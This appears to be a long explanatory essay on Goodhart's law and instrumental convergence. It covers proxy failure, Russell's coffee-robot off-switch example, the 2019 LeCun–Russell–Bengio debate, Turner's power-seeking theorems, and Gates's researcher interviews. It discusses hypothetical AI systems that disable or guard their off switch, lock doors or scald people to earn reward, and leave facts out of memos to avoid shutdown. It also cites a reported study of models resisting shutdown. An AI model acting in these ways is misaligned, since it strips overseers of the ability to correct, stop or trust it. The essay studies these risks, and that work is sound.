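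A practitioner would first think of adding water to the objective. In this example, maximizing x + 0.5y still gives x = 10 and y = 0, because a unit of output is worth more than a unit of water. If the weight on y rises above 1, the solution jumps to y = 10 and no output. The solution goes to one extreme or the other because both the objective and the limit are linear. Maximizing √x + √y instead gives 5 of each, and maximizing x + 0.5y while requiring y to be at least 3 gives x = 7 and y = 3.

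The example also depends on x and y competing for the same ten units. With separate limits, an optimizer would have no reason to touch the water. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim may not hold if the system only has to bring the variables it cares about to ordinary values. For example, a factory told to reach x = 6 can do so with any amount of water from 0 to 4.

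*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. But uncertainty doesn't always prevent them. Suppose the factory isn't sure whether the limit is 10 or 8, and exceeding it would wreck the machinery. A careful optimizer would stop at x = 8 but still set y to 0, because its caution protects only output. Uncertainty helps the river only if the optimizer suspects that it might need the water later.

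### Four ways a proxy can fail

Russell's claim describes one way Goodhart's law can operate. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, two of which arise from selection alone and were discussed earlier. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. It affects every imperfect measure, but it usually leads to nothing worse than disappointment.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. A planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals, like the cobra breeders mentioned earlier. The other party can also act first, by working out which measure the person in charge will use and favouring options that score well on it while serving its own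 ends. An AI system that had its own goals and knew how its developers scored it would be in that position.

The mechanism closest to Russell's argument is extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches cases where the old link between proxy and goal fails. In one of the two versions Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the proxy is too simple. Suppose the true value of a setting m is m − 0.01m³, and all the observations lie between 0 and 2. Over that range the true value is within 4% of m, so m looks like an excellent proxy, even on a validation set drawn from the same range. But the true value peaks at about 3.8 when m is just under 6, falls back to zero at m = 10, and reaches −60 at m = 20.

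In the other version, the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so equal readings no longer mean equal damage. Wind speed also varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. More observations could in principle correct the formula for m, but what happens higher up can't be learned from any amount of data collected near the ground.

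*Constructing Goodhart* points out that it is surprisingly hard to construct a case where optimizing a reasonable proxy is worse than not optimizing at all. It uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that was judged by the number of nails it made and turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to install, because extra machines don't affect a nail's size or strength. The
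 proxy fails when the factory chooses the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails by making each one worse. Even then, a factory with a randomly chosen mould might be producing giant useless nails, in which case a smaller mould would improve both number and size.

The harm begins once the easy improvements are gone and any further gain in one respect costs something in another. The factory on the river shows the same pattern if what people really want is x times y and the search begins with resources to spare:

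| Output x (the proxy) | Water y | True value x × y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and the true value rise together up to x = 8. A network that starts from random weights has a lot of room to improve on both at once, which may be part of why practitioners so often find that harder optimization gives better results. A later round of training that starts from an already capable model probably has less room.

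### Do the weights go to extremes?

Years later Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied that intuitions from this sort of mathematics are poor guides to deep learning. If forgotten variables tended towards extreme values, one might expect a network's weights to do so too. Most stay moderate, though some weights in the layers that rescale the network's internal signals can grow into the hundreds. In a standard mathematical idealization of very wide networks, the average change in a weight during training even goes to zero.

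This is true of weights, but Russell's variables describe the world, and moderate weights can produce extreme values of those variables. Suppose a model divides the factory's ten units by adding up its weights to get w, then setting x = 10/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and leaving y = 10 − x. At w = 0 the split is even. Training to raise x pushes w up, and by w = 5 only about 0.07 units of water remain. If a hundred weights feed into that sum, each has to move by only 0.05. The result about very wide networks is similar, since each weight can move less when more weights contribute to the change. Pope called the example mostly irrelevant and used it to show how the two kinds of intuition differ.

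Pope's other, broader argument is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shows no sign of wanting a low prediction loss, even though it was trained intensively to lower that loss. Asked to choose its own training material, it doesn't pick the most predictable text available. Russell's claim is about a system that optimizes an objective in the world, and Pope's example is evidence that training on an objective need not produce such a system. Russell's claim could still be true, but the way people train networks isn't enough to show that they will become the agent he describes. It's less clear how far Pope's example applies to later systems, because GPT-3 had hardly any opportunity to act on the world.

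### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's measure does not distinguish training a network from acting in the world. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued for separating them. Selection means trying many candidates and keeping the best. Simulated annealing, for example, builds a candidate solution, gets a score for it and tries again, and a bad candidate wastes only computing time. Control means having one attempt, in which each action affects what is possible afterwards. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course using its sensors, but it flies only one path.

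Bits of optimization are fairly well defined for selection, because an observer can inspect the candidates and the scoring rule. To measure a guided missile's optimization power, an observer would have to imagine the paths it didn't take, estimate how likely each would have been without guidance, and perhaps guess its target.

Some controllers work by searching. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by comparing many imaginary ones. Demski considers this the best known way of building a powerful controller. The search can only be as good as the program's model of its situation, and playing the chosen move in the real game tests that model.

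Training is mostly selection. The K2 team could discard whole branches of a run because only the final weights mattered. Demski observes that people would be reluctant to run gradient descent on a network while it is serving customers, because performance can drop sharply before it improves. The ideal agent, by contrast, is a controller with a search inside it. Much of practitioners' confidence that they can stop and rewind comes from selection, where an engineer can restore an earlier checkpoint. Much of the theorists' worry concerns control, where a model may have already taken an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

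The boundary between selection and control is blurry in places. Suppose a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. The options never change, which resembles selection, but every pull costs real money, and Demski counts this as control. Demski ends the post still "somewhat confused" about the distinction.

The definition that Hubinger and colleagues use has a gap because it counts only systems that search internally. A plant grows towards the light and achieves complicated things without, as far as anyone can tell, comparing plans. Demski thought that something similar but much more powerful could push the world in a bad direction without planning to deceive anyone. Finding no search inside a model would therefore be good news about some dangers but provide little evidence about others.

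### Bounded services

Drexler (2018), in a talk called *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people had formed their ideas of advanced AI by extrapolating from human thinking, because the AI systems of the time were rudimentary. By 2018 there were plenty of capable systems to use as evidence instead. In his 2019 report of the same name, he proposes building very capable AI as a collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a book or designing a component. Developing new services would be one of the tasks, so the collection could keep improving without any single agent pursuing goals of its own.

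Drexler accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and uses it to argue that instrumental convergence has limited scope. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with a small one. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received, and making it more intelligent would not give it one. The economic theorem behind Omohundro's argument does not contradict this, because even trivial agents can satisfy its conditions.

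On this view, stronger optimization can make a system safer. A competitive race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't help it go fast. Drexler expects optimization to remove what an AI's task doesn't need in the same way, when the task has limits in space, time and scope and the objective penalizes resource use and side effects. If the factory's objective gives no credit for output above 6 and subtracts 0.1 for each unit produced, it becomes min(x, 6) − 0.1x, which is highest at x = 6. A stronger search gets closer to 6, and going past 6 would lower the score.

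However, that objective doesn't protect the river if the factory finds a cheaper process that poisons it. Drexler therefore also wants a penalty for side effects that matter to people, but somebody then has to specify what those are, which was Russell's original problem. Drexler proposes training models on large collections of human opinions to predict what people would approve of, and using them alongside human oversight. Such a model would also be a proxy, and a strong enough search for plans it rates highly might find ones it has misjudged. It seems safer to use the model to check plans made for other reasons than to maximize its ratings.

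One of Drexler's predictions has held up poorly. He expected developers to strip out abilities that a task didn't need, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. Instead, people now use the same large language model to translate, plan and write software. Drexler later kept his central idea in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, describing general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A general model can still do bounded jobs, so much depends on whether people keep giving it such jobs.

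Like Turner, Drexler warned against assuming that a trained agent values its reward. But he also imagined someone giving a reinforcement learning system access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet on a fall in prices and then cause one by crashing a power grid. This could happen whether the system wanted the money or had merely learned the actions that brought it in.

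## The 2019 debate over self-preserving machines

In late September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to "Don't Fear the Terminator", a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolved in some animals but which nobody has to build into a machine. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed in the comments.

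A reader named Elliot Olds began by applying essentially Omohundro's point to an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Stuart Russell then made the argument with a simpler example, a robot that fetches coffee.

### The coffee robot

Russell's example was a toy Markov decision process (MDP), a model that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. Russell's robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct, the optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human interferes.

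Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it disables the switch, a milder version of Russell's button, its expected reward is 1. If the chance of being switched off is only 1%, disabling the switch gains just 0.01, but the objective includes no penalty to offset that gain.

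LeCun replied that he understood the argument and thought it relevant only "in a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Designers would include safeguard terms in the objective, he wrote, and would have a way to add more when the machine did something they hadn't foreseen. Once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would have no reason to stay on. If those measures failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second one that specialized in stopping it.

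The arithmetic supports LeCun on safeguard terms, since any penalty above 0.1 for disabling the switch removes the incentive to do it. Designers don't need to know the exact risk, because a penalty of 1 is enough for any chance of interference below 100%. But the penalty has to grow with the reward for the job. If the robot has to fetch a hundred coffees and faces the same 10% risk once, before it starts, disabling the switch raises the expected reward from 90 to 100, so a penalty of 1 is far too small. LeCun's point about what happens after the delivery also doesn't help someone who wants to stop the robot halfway.

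Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that people have strong commercial reasons to release AI before they get it right. For example, if the designers set a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the switch, the robot could instead lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and lose only 0.02 for the time this takes.

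| What the robot does | Chance of delivering coffee | Deductions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 90% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Disables the switch | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Locks the door | 100% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The best plan is now to lock the door, and raising the penalty on the switch to 1,000 would not change that. If there are twenty ways to keep people away from the switch, and the designers have a 95% chance of thinking of each one independently, they have only about a 36% chance of thinking of all twenty.

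Designers can avoid some of this by rewarding an outcome instead of penalizing a list of actions. If the robot also earns 1 whenever somebody switches it off, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Locking the door is worth only 0.98, so the robot has no reason to do it, even if the designers didn't think of doors. But coffee machines can break, and if the robot has only a 95% chance of getting coffee, the surest way to earn its reward is to get somebody to switch it off, for example by spilling coffee on them.

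Russell's own remedy was to leave the machine uncertain about its objective. Suppose a person reaches for the robot's off switch, which suggests that something may be wrong. Carrying on is now equally likely to be worth 1 (coffee) or −2 (a scalded child), an average of −0.5. Stopping is worth 0, so the robot does better by its own standards if it lets the person switch it off. This works only as long as the robot treats the person's reaction as evidence about what it should do.

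Zador doubted that harming the human would be the best plan outside the toy example. He argued that people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, and that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its switch instead. He thought the situations in which killing everyone was optimal were close to "a set of measure 0", meaning that a situation picked at random would almost never be one of them. Russell answered that he had only described the optimal solution to the MDP as he had defined it. He compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s could have been a 3.

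Zador's point matters for real machines. If attacking the human carries a 15% chance that other people stop the robot, the attack is worth 0.85 and leaving the human alone is worth 0.9. But the threat of retaliation mainly deters conspicuous plans, and people might not retaliate against a robot that locked a door. Russell noted that he also wanted to avoid the forcefield, since it would leave nobody able to turn the robot off.

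### Facebook's own objective

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, citing social media systems that select content to maximize clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He argued that people change an objective when it has bad side effects.

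Russell thought this proved his case. Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people for hours every day, and had changed the objective because it was wrong. He added that the new objective was presumably fixed too, and that it served a company built to maximize profit.

The episode supports both of them. Competent people deployed a poor objective on an enormous scale, so making that mistake doesn't require the stupidity LeCun had described. They also replaced it, and the recommendation system did nothing to stop them, but it had no way to do so, just as the training algorithm in the K2 runs had no way to resist a rollback.

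By the end of the thread, LeCun proposed that everyone could agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when harm appears. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

Russell's argument also applies to that risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody changes the robot's objective from coffee to tea. Fetching tea is worth nothing under the coffee objective, so blocking the edit is worth 0.1, the same as blocking the switch. Editable objectives are therefore safe only if the system doesn't judge the edit by its current objective or can't prevent it. LeCun seems to have had the second case in mind, since he expected engineers to have direct access to the machine's firmware.

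LeCun had a better argument about the AI systems of the time. He wrote that developers trained them in advance on some objective, and that the systems then did their tasks "with no regards to the objective". Pope later made the same point about GPT-3. Russell had claimed that pretty much all AI systems operated by optimizing a fixed objective, which was true of how developers trained them but misleading about what most of them did afterwards. LeCun also said that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could find new strategies in the real world. Companies now build agents out of language models, so this point is less reassuring than it was.

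*Fetch The Coffee!*, a post from October 2019, suggests that people were picturing two robots at once. One is a kind of Roomba with a cup holder, whose programmers decided in advance what coffee is and how to carry it. It could scald someone's ankle, but it can't plan anything worse. The other can follow almost any spoken instruction. It has to work out whose coffee the speaker means, whether to freeze it to avoid spills, and whether downloading a picture of a cup would do. According to the post, it is unclear why a robot that gets all of that right would wrongly decide that killing someone on the way is acceptable. A machine with that much general understanding might have some safeguards without anyone adding them.

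One commenter objected that such a robot might understand requests perfectly and still aim at something else. A robot whose actual objective was to satisfy as many requests as possible might fetch the coffee exactly as asked while breeding creatures in the basement that made easy requests. The distinction between understanding a request and aiming to fulfill it is sound, but the breeding scenario requires a much more ambitious machine than fetching coffee does. Much of the 2019 dispute was thus about whether the right reference class was the Roomba, a system that understands instructions, or a system that maximizes a score for following them.

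### Bengio's two contributions

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, kept the discussion going, tried to summarize it fairly, and raised a point that came from training networks.

LeCun had suggested that if AI systems ever became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives, people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives instead. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network, the generator, produces fake pictures and another, the discriminator, scores how real they look. Developers usually train the two together, so that the discriminator learns to catch new kinds of fake.

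Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If developers hold the discriminator fixed and keep optimizing the generator against it, the generator converges on a single kind of output, unless they also reward variety. For example, if a fixed discriminator scores 1,000 convincing pictures at 0.90 each and mistakenly scores one smudge at 0.99, a generator that maximizes its average score will produce the smudge every time. Suppose developers add a variety bonus equal to 0.1 times the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the generator spreads its choices. The best probability for each picture is then proportional to e^(score/0.1), which makes the smudge about 2.5 times as likely as any other picture, or roughly 0.25% of the output. The bonus makes the optimization milder, so the same scoring mistake has little effect.

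Bengio added that practitioners are also wary of learned evaluators in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, a network called the critic estimates how well things will turn out. He explained that because these estimates are biased, developers use them as a baseline to reduce noise in training rather than as the objective.

This uses practitioners' experience to support the theorists' worry. Someone who has never read Bostrom can learn from a failed GAN that an optimizer will exploit the errors of a fixed judge. That lesson doesn't rule out LeCun's proposal, because the judge could keep learning, as discriminators normally do. But a discriminator learns from fakes that have already fooled it, and the only harm is a bad picture. Bengio later made the related point that powerful agents' mistakes could threaten a whole society and leave people little time to react.

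He also guessed at why the two sides kept talking past each other. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people could fix the value alignment problem, he wrote, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If so, this part of their dispute was about the burden of proof. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths. Few industries could get permission to run that risk, but AI's supporters also expect larger benefits than most industries offer.

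However, neither LeCun nor Zador had given a figure, and two people could both accept "99.9%" but disagree about the facts because they take it to refer to different things. If it is the chance that each of 1,000 independent systems turns out safe, there is a 63% chance that at least one does not.

### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence when the debate began. The main difficulty was defining "most goals" precisely. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) did so by counting reward functions, which assign a reward to each state.

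Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states and stay there forever. In one state it is off, and it can reach the other three, A, B and C, only by staying on. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, its best choice is the state with the highest reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to being off in 6 of them and to A, B or C in the other 18, so staying on is best in three quarters of the cases. The fraction is the same if the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, provided ties are impossible. If an agent that stays on can reach 99 end states, the fraction rises to 99%.

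The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes being off the best option, exchanging the rewards of "off" and A makes A the best option, so the new assignment favours staying on. Swapping back recovers the original, so two different assignments never turn into the same one. At least as many assignments therefore favour staying on as favour being off. Turner and colleagues extend this to any two actions where the end states reachable through one include a relabelled copy of those reachable through the other. At least as many versions of a reward function then favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the other action.

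Suppose Pac-Man kept the same ghosts and maze but used a different reward function in place of the usual score. Most reward functions would still make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes, while a dead one is stuck on a single "game over" screen.

The theorem supports Russell's claim that self-preservation doesn't require an instinct, but it doesn't refute LeCun's argument that designers would pick sensible reward functions, because designers don't pick them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, but added that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

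One commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!* compared the situation to a computer terminal that will probably explode if someone types random characters into it. The sensible response is to find out what makes it explode, rather than carry on as before because nobody types at random. The analogy seems right as a reason for care, but it gives no estimate of how often careful typing would cause an explosion.

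The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more basic objection to counting in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 end states and staying awake offers three, then 97% of the reward orders favour going to Dreamland. Anyone who takes the count as a prediction should conclude that designers can make AI safe by adding a large enough Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, because counting one sheep is much like counting another. But then we can infer little about the agent's behaviour from the number of states, and that applies to the single off state too.

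This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to using the theorem to answer the claim that machines would need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown, because that answer only has to show that they might avoid it without one. Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Most people seek money to some degree but would never rob a bank, let alone try to take over the world, because they also care about other things.

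Turner later criticized his own result. In a review of the 2019 debate, he complained that the participants should have asked how likely power-seeking was to be optimal, or to result from training, given their beliefs about an agent's likely objectives. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) then dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They considered a range of decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience, and found that many are "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting such as the reward can steer them towards different outcomes. This result is more realistic, but it still counts settings and leaves open which ones training would produce.

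In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the theorem. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and he referred readers to his argument that reward is not the optimization target. The theorem is about agents that maximize the reward function, but training need not produce such an agent, which was also the point of his warning about the word "reward". LeCun had made a similar distinction in 2019.

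### Whether AI should have goals

Bengio changed his mind more than anyone else in the thread. In April 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, asked him why, in 2019, he had played down the risk of losing control of AI. In the highlights Wiblin published, Bengio says he had expected the danger to be far off, and that he was working on making AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT came out, he was too concerned for his children to keep ignoring the danger. Wiblin pointed out that this sort of explanation rarely persuades opponents, who can just as easily say that worried people have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that there was no substitute for going through the arguments one by one.

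He now holds the view about risk that he once attributed to Russell. In the full interview with 80,000 Hours, he considers even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong unacceptable, though he doesn't claim that the AI companies' current safety methods are bound to fail.

Bengio's proposed solution, "Scientist AI", is an AI that would understand the world without having goals of its own. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome. The training data would label each statement as a verified fact or as something somebody claimed, so that the model would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true instead of predicting what a person would say next.

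At a summit in Delhi, Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without having goals. LeCun attacked the idea in a February 2026 post, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He writes that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe, but says this is "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He recommends building systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within safety guardrails they can't violate.

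The kind of machine LeCun wants to build is in tension with his position in 2019. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes a machine with a model of the world that predicts what follows from each action. A user would specify a target state, and the machine would search for a sequence of actions to reach it. This is much closer to the theorists' ideal agent than today's language models are. The old reply that systems carry out their tasks without regard to the objective would no longer apply, and the machine's safety would depend on the guardrails.

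A guardrail that the robot can't violate is stronger than a penalty, because no amount of coffee can outweigh it. But a rule against disabling the switch still permits locking the door. A better rule, that a person must always be able to turn the robot off, would forbid both. To follow it, though, the robot has to predict whether a plan would leave the person able to turn it off, and a strong search could exploit mistakes in those predictions, as it could with Drexler's model of human approval.

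Bengio told 80,000 Hours much the same thing, applying his earlier remark about fixed discriminators to agents. An agent trained separately from its guardrail could find cases that the guardrail misjudges, as people do when they trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail as a single network and having it estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. With a 1% limit on the risk of harm, for example, a plan with an estimated risk of 0.5%, give or take 5 percentage points, would be rejected even though the estimate is below the limit. A plan with an estimated risk of 0.2%, give or take 0.1 points, would pass.

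Bengio says he has mathematical guarantees that such a system would be vanishingly unlikely to do serious harm on its own, if its training meets certain conditions. Early versions probably won't meet them, and the guarantees don't cover people who use the system to do harm. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than accidental loss of control. LeCun also worries about who controls AI. At the VivaTech conference, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal.

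Bengio's and LeCun's designs are closer than their public exchange suggests. Bengio also expects people to want agents, and plans to build them by asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. Both designs would therefore pursue goals that people had set, within limits. LeCun would build those goals into the machine from the start, while Bengio would supply them through questions to a predictor that has no goals of its own.

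LeCun and Bengio disagree about a factual question, whether current language models have objectives. LeCun says they have none, while Bengio says they have implicit ones, such as a drive for self-preservation picked up from human writing and subgoals that emerge from reinforcement learning. Experiments can provide evidence on this question. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a study in which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report that some leading models resist shutdown when they have unfinished tasks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) counters that it would take substantially more evidence to show that shutting AI down will be catastrophically difficult.

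LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether guardrails would hold in a machine that plans, and for now the dispute is over what to compare such a machine to. In 2019 LeCun compared safeguards to the brakes on a car and said that early jetliners had lost their wings before engineers learned to build them properly. More recently, he has compared future AI systems to PhD students who may be cleverer than their advisor but still take direction, and told Manyika that people "will still be their boss". Bengio compares them to networks that exploit the errors of whatever judges them. Experiments could eventually show which comparison fits better, but LeCun thinks his kind of machine still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, can't afford to train a full-sized version of the kind Bengio proposes.

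## Interviews and surveys of researchers, 2022 to 2026

LeCun, Russell and Bengio are unusually prominent, and their argument is a poor guide to what most machine learning researchers think. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented the two main arguments about dangerous optimizers to 97 researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were selected at random from those who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five were found through recommendations.

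Most participants were young academics. Their average age was about 31, 38 of them were PhD students, and only 21 worked purely in industry. They knew a great deal about training neural networks, but probably few had trained models at the scale of the largest companies.

In a talk about the preliminary results, Gates (2022) explained that the invitations did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already had strong views on those risks. The invitations offered payment for an interview about how researchers see AI and its future. Few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

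### What Gates asked

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and included a story about an AI that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates pointed out that nobody knows how to turn instructions like these into mathematics, then asked for a reaction to the alignment argument, which is that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

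In the next part of the story, people must approve the AI's big plans, and they want a one-page memo about each. The AI notices that they shut it down if it includes certain facts. A shutdown would reduce its expected profit, so it leaves those facts out, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and whether that was dangerous. This was the instrumental argument, essentially Omohundro's point about the chess robot.

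In the interviews, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument (58%) said at some point that it was valid. For the instrumental argument, the figure was 55 of 91 (60%). Both percentages are generous, because they count anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. But 58 of the 95 also said at some point that the alignment argument was invalid, so at least 18 must have said both. If everyone who ever objected were counted as rejecting the argument, acceptance would be at most 39% for the alignment argument and 44% for the instrumental one. The interviews are better evidence that many researchers had mixed views than that a majority agreed.

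The wording makes the answers harder to interpret, because each question combined a claim about what AI would do with a claim that this would be dangerous. When Gates put the same questions to the audience at the talk, one person agreed about the incentive but was unsure about the danger. An interviewee with that view could have been counted as either accepting or rejecting the argument. The word "exactly" also complicates the answers, since some interviewees objected that alignment needn't be perfect, which addresses that word more than the underlying worry.

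Gates also deliberately argued back, because they wanted to discuss the arguments and not just collect opinions. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, they suggest that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee affects how open people are to an argument, separately from how persuasive it is. The audience at the talk agreed much more readily than the interviewees had, but they had just heard a 23-minute case for taking the risk seriously, and people who chose to attend may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

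### What the doubters said

Researchers who rejected the instrumental argument most often said that nobody would design the objective that way. LeCun had made a similar argument in 2019. In *Interview with cvgig*, a computational neuroscientist told Gates that the argument was "very dependent on the objective function that you select", and that making a robot CEO maximize profit seemed "pretty ridiculous". The neuroscientist said the CEO should maximize happiness within the company or in the whole population.

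But the neuroscientist had just said "I completely agree" to the alignment argument, and went on to say that very simple objectives produce pathological results in large, complex systems. They doubted that a society, or even a single company, could ever agree on an objective. This is closer to Russell's position than to LeCun's, although a tag such as "won't design loss function this way" would group the neuroscientist with LeCun.

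The objection also assumes that somebody writes the objective down. With a reward model, much of the objective is learned from judgements, and nobody has chosen its details. A developer can still decide which judgements to collect, but is less able to promise that the learned objective contains no bad incentives.

Many interviewees expected people, or other AI systems, to oversee the AI. Gates's story already includes oversight, but the AI gets around it by writing a misleading memo. To answer the argument, the overseers would have to do more than read the memo, for example by checking the AI's records themselves or getting a second system to look for omissions. Gates liked the idea of good human oversight but worried that an AI that reasoned better than its overseers could deceive them.

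Others said that developers would test the system before releasing it. This works for faults that show up during the tests. In the story, suppose the testers ask for memos about fifty plans, all harmless. The AI has nothing to hide, so it writes fifty honest memos. To find the fault, the testers need to include a plan they would reject if they knew everything about it, and they need an independent way to learn what the memo left out. Testing is therefore a reasonable answer to the objection that designers make mistakes, but its value depends on whether the testers think to include such a plan.

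Some people proposed not telling the AI that it could be shut down. Gates replied that a system that had to navigate the real world would probably work out that machines can be switched off. Others thought people could always stop it physically, to which Gates replied that a system as clever as a human might anticipate this and copy itself elsewhere. Gates conceded that the AI systems of 2022 did none of this, and thought they were too poor at reasoning. The shutdown experiments cited in *ShutdownMod* make that concession out of date, although resisting shutdown in an experiment is much less than escaping over the internet.

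Another group pointed out that people have alignment problems too. They disagree with each other and pursue their own interests, yet society copes. Gates gave reasons to think AI would be different. Most people have much less power than a very capable AI might, and they resemble each other in biology and background, whereas an AI's values could be stranger. The difference in power is the more convincing reason. A language model trained on human writing might have quite familiar values, but that would be little reassurance if it were so powerful that nobody could restrain it.

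Gates sympathized most with people who said it was too early to predict how future systems would fail. A researcher in the 1950s who worried about AI would not have known about deep learning and could have made little progress. This objection depends on how far away advanced AI is, and waiting would be sensible if it were 200 years away. About three quarters of the interviewees expected advanced AI eventually. Of those, 32% said it would arrive within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, and 18% said longer (some gave more than one answer). The interviews took place about nine months before ChatGPT's release, and the argument for waiting is much weaker now that companies sell language models that plan and act.

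Seventeen interviewees said that misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and eleven said that other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Several interviewees mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interview period. One neuroscientist worried about government surveillance and automated weapons, and thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was more likely than AI to make society collapse. Interviewees with these views were generally still worried about AI, because of what people would do with an optimizer that worked as intended.

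### Does daily work shape the answer?

If practitioners and theorists disagree because they have different optimizers in mind, practitioners who work with different systems might also disagree with each other. Reinforcement learning researchers train agents that act to earn a score. Vision researchers mostly train networks to label or produce pictures, and concerns about an off switch don't obviously apply to such networks. Reinforcement learning researchers might therefore find both arguments more plausible, especially the instrumental one.

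Gates's team used the interviewees' websites and Google Scholar pages to sort them by research area. "Rejected" below means that an interviewee responded to the argument but never called it valid.

| Research area | Rejected the alignment argument | Rejected the instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% |
| Robotics | 38% | 50% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% |
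| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related areas | 18% | 29% |

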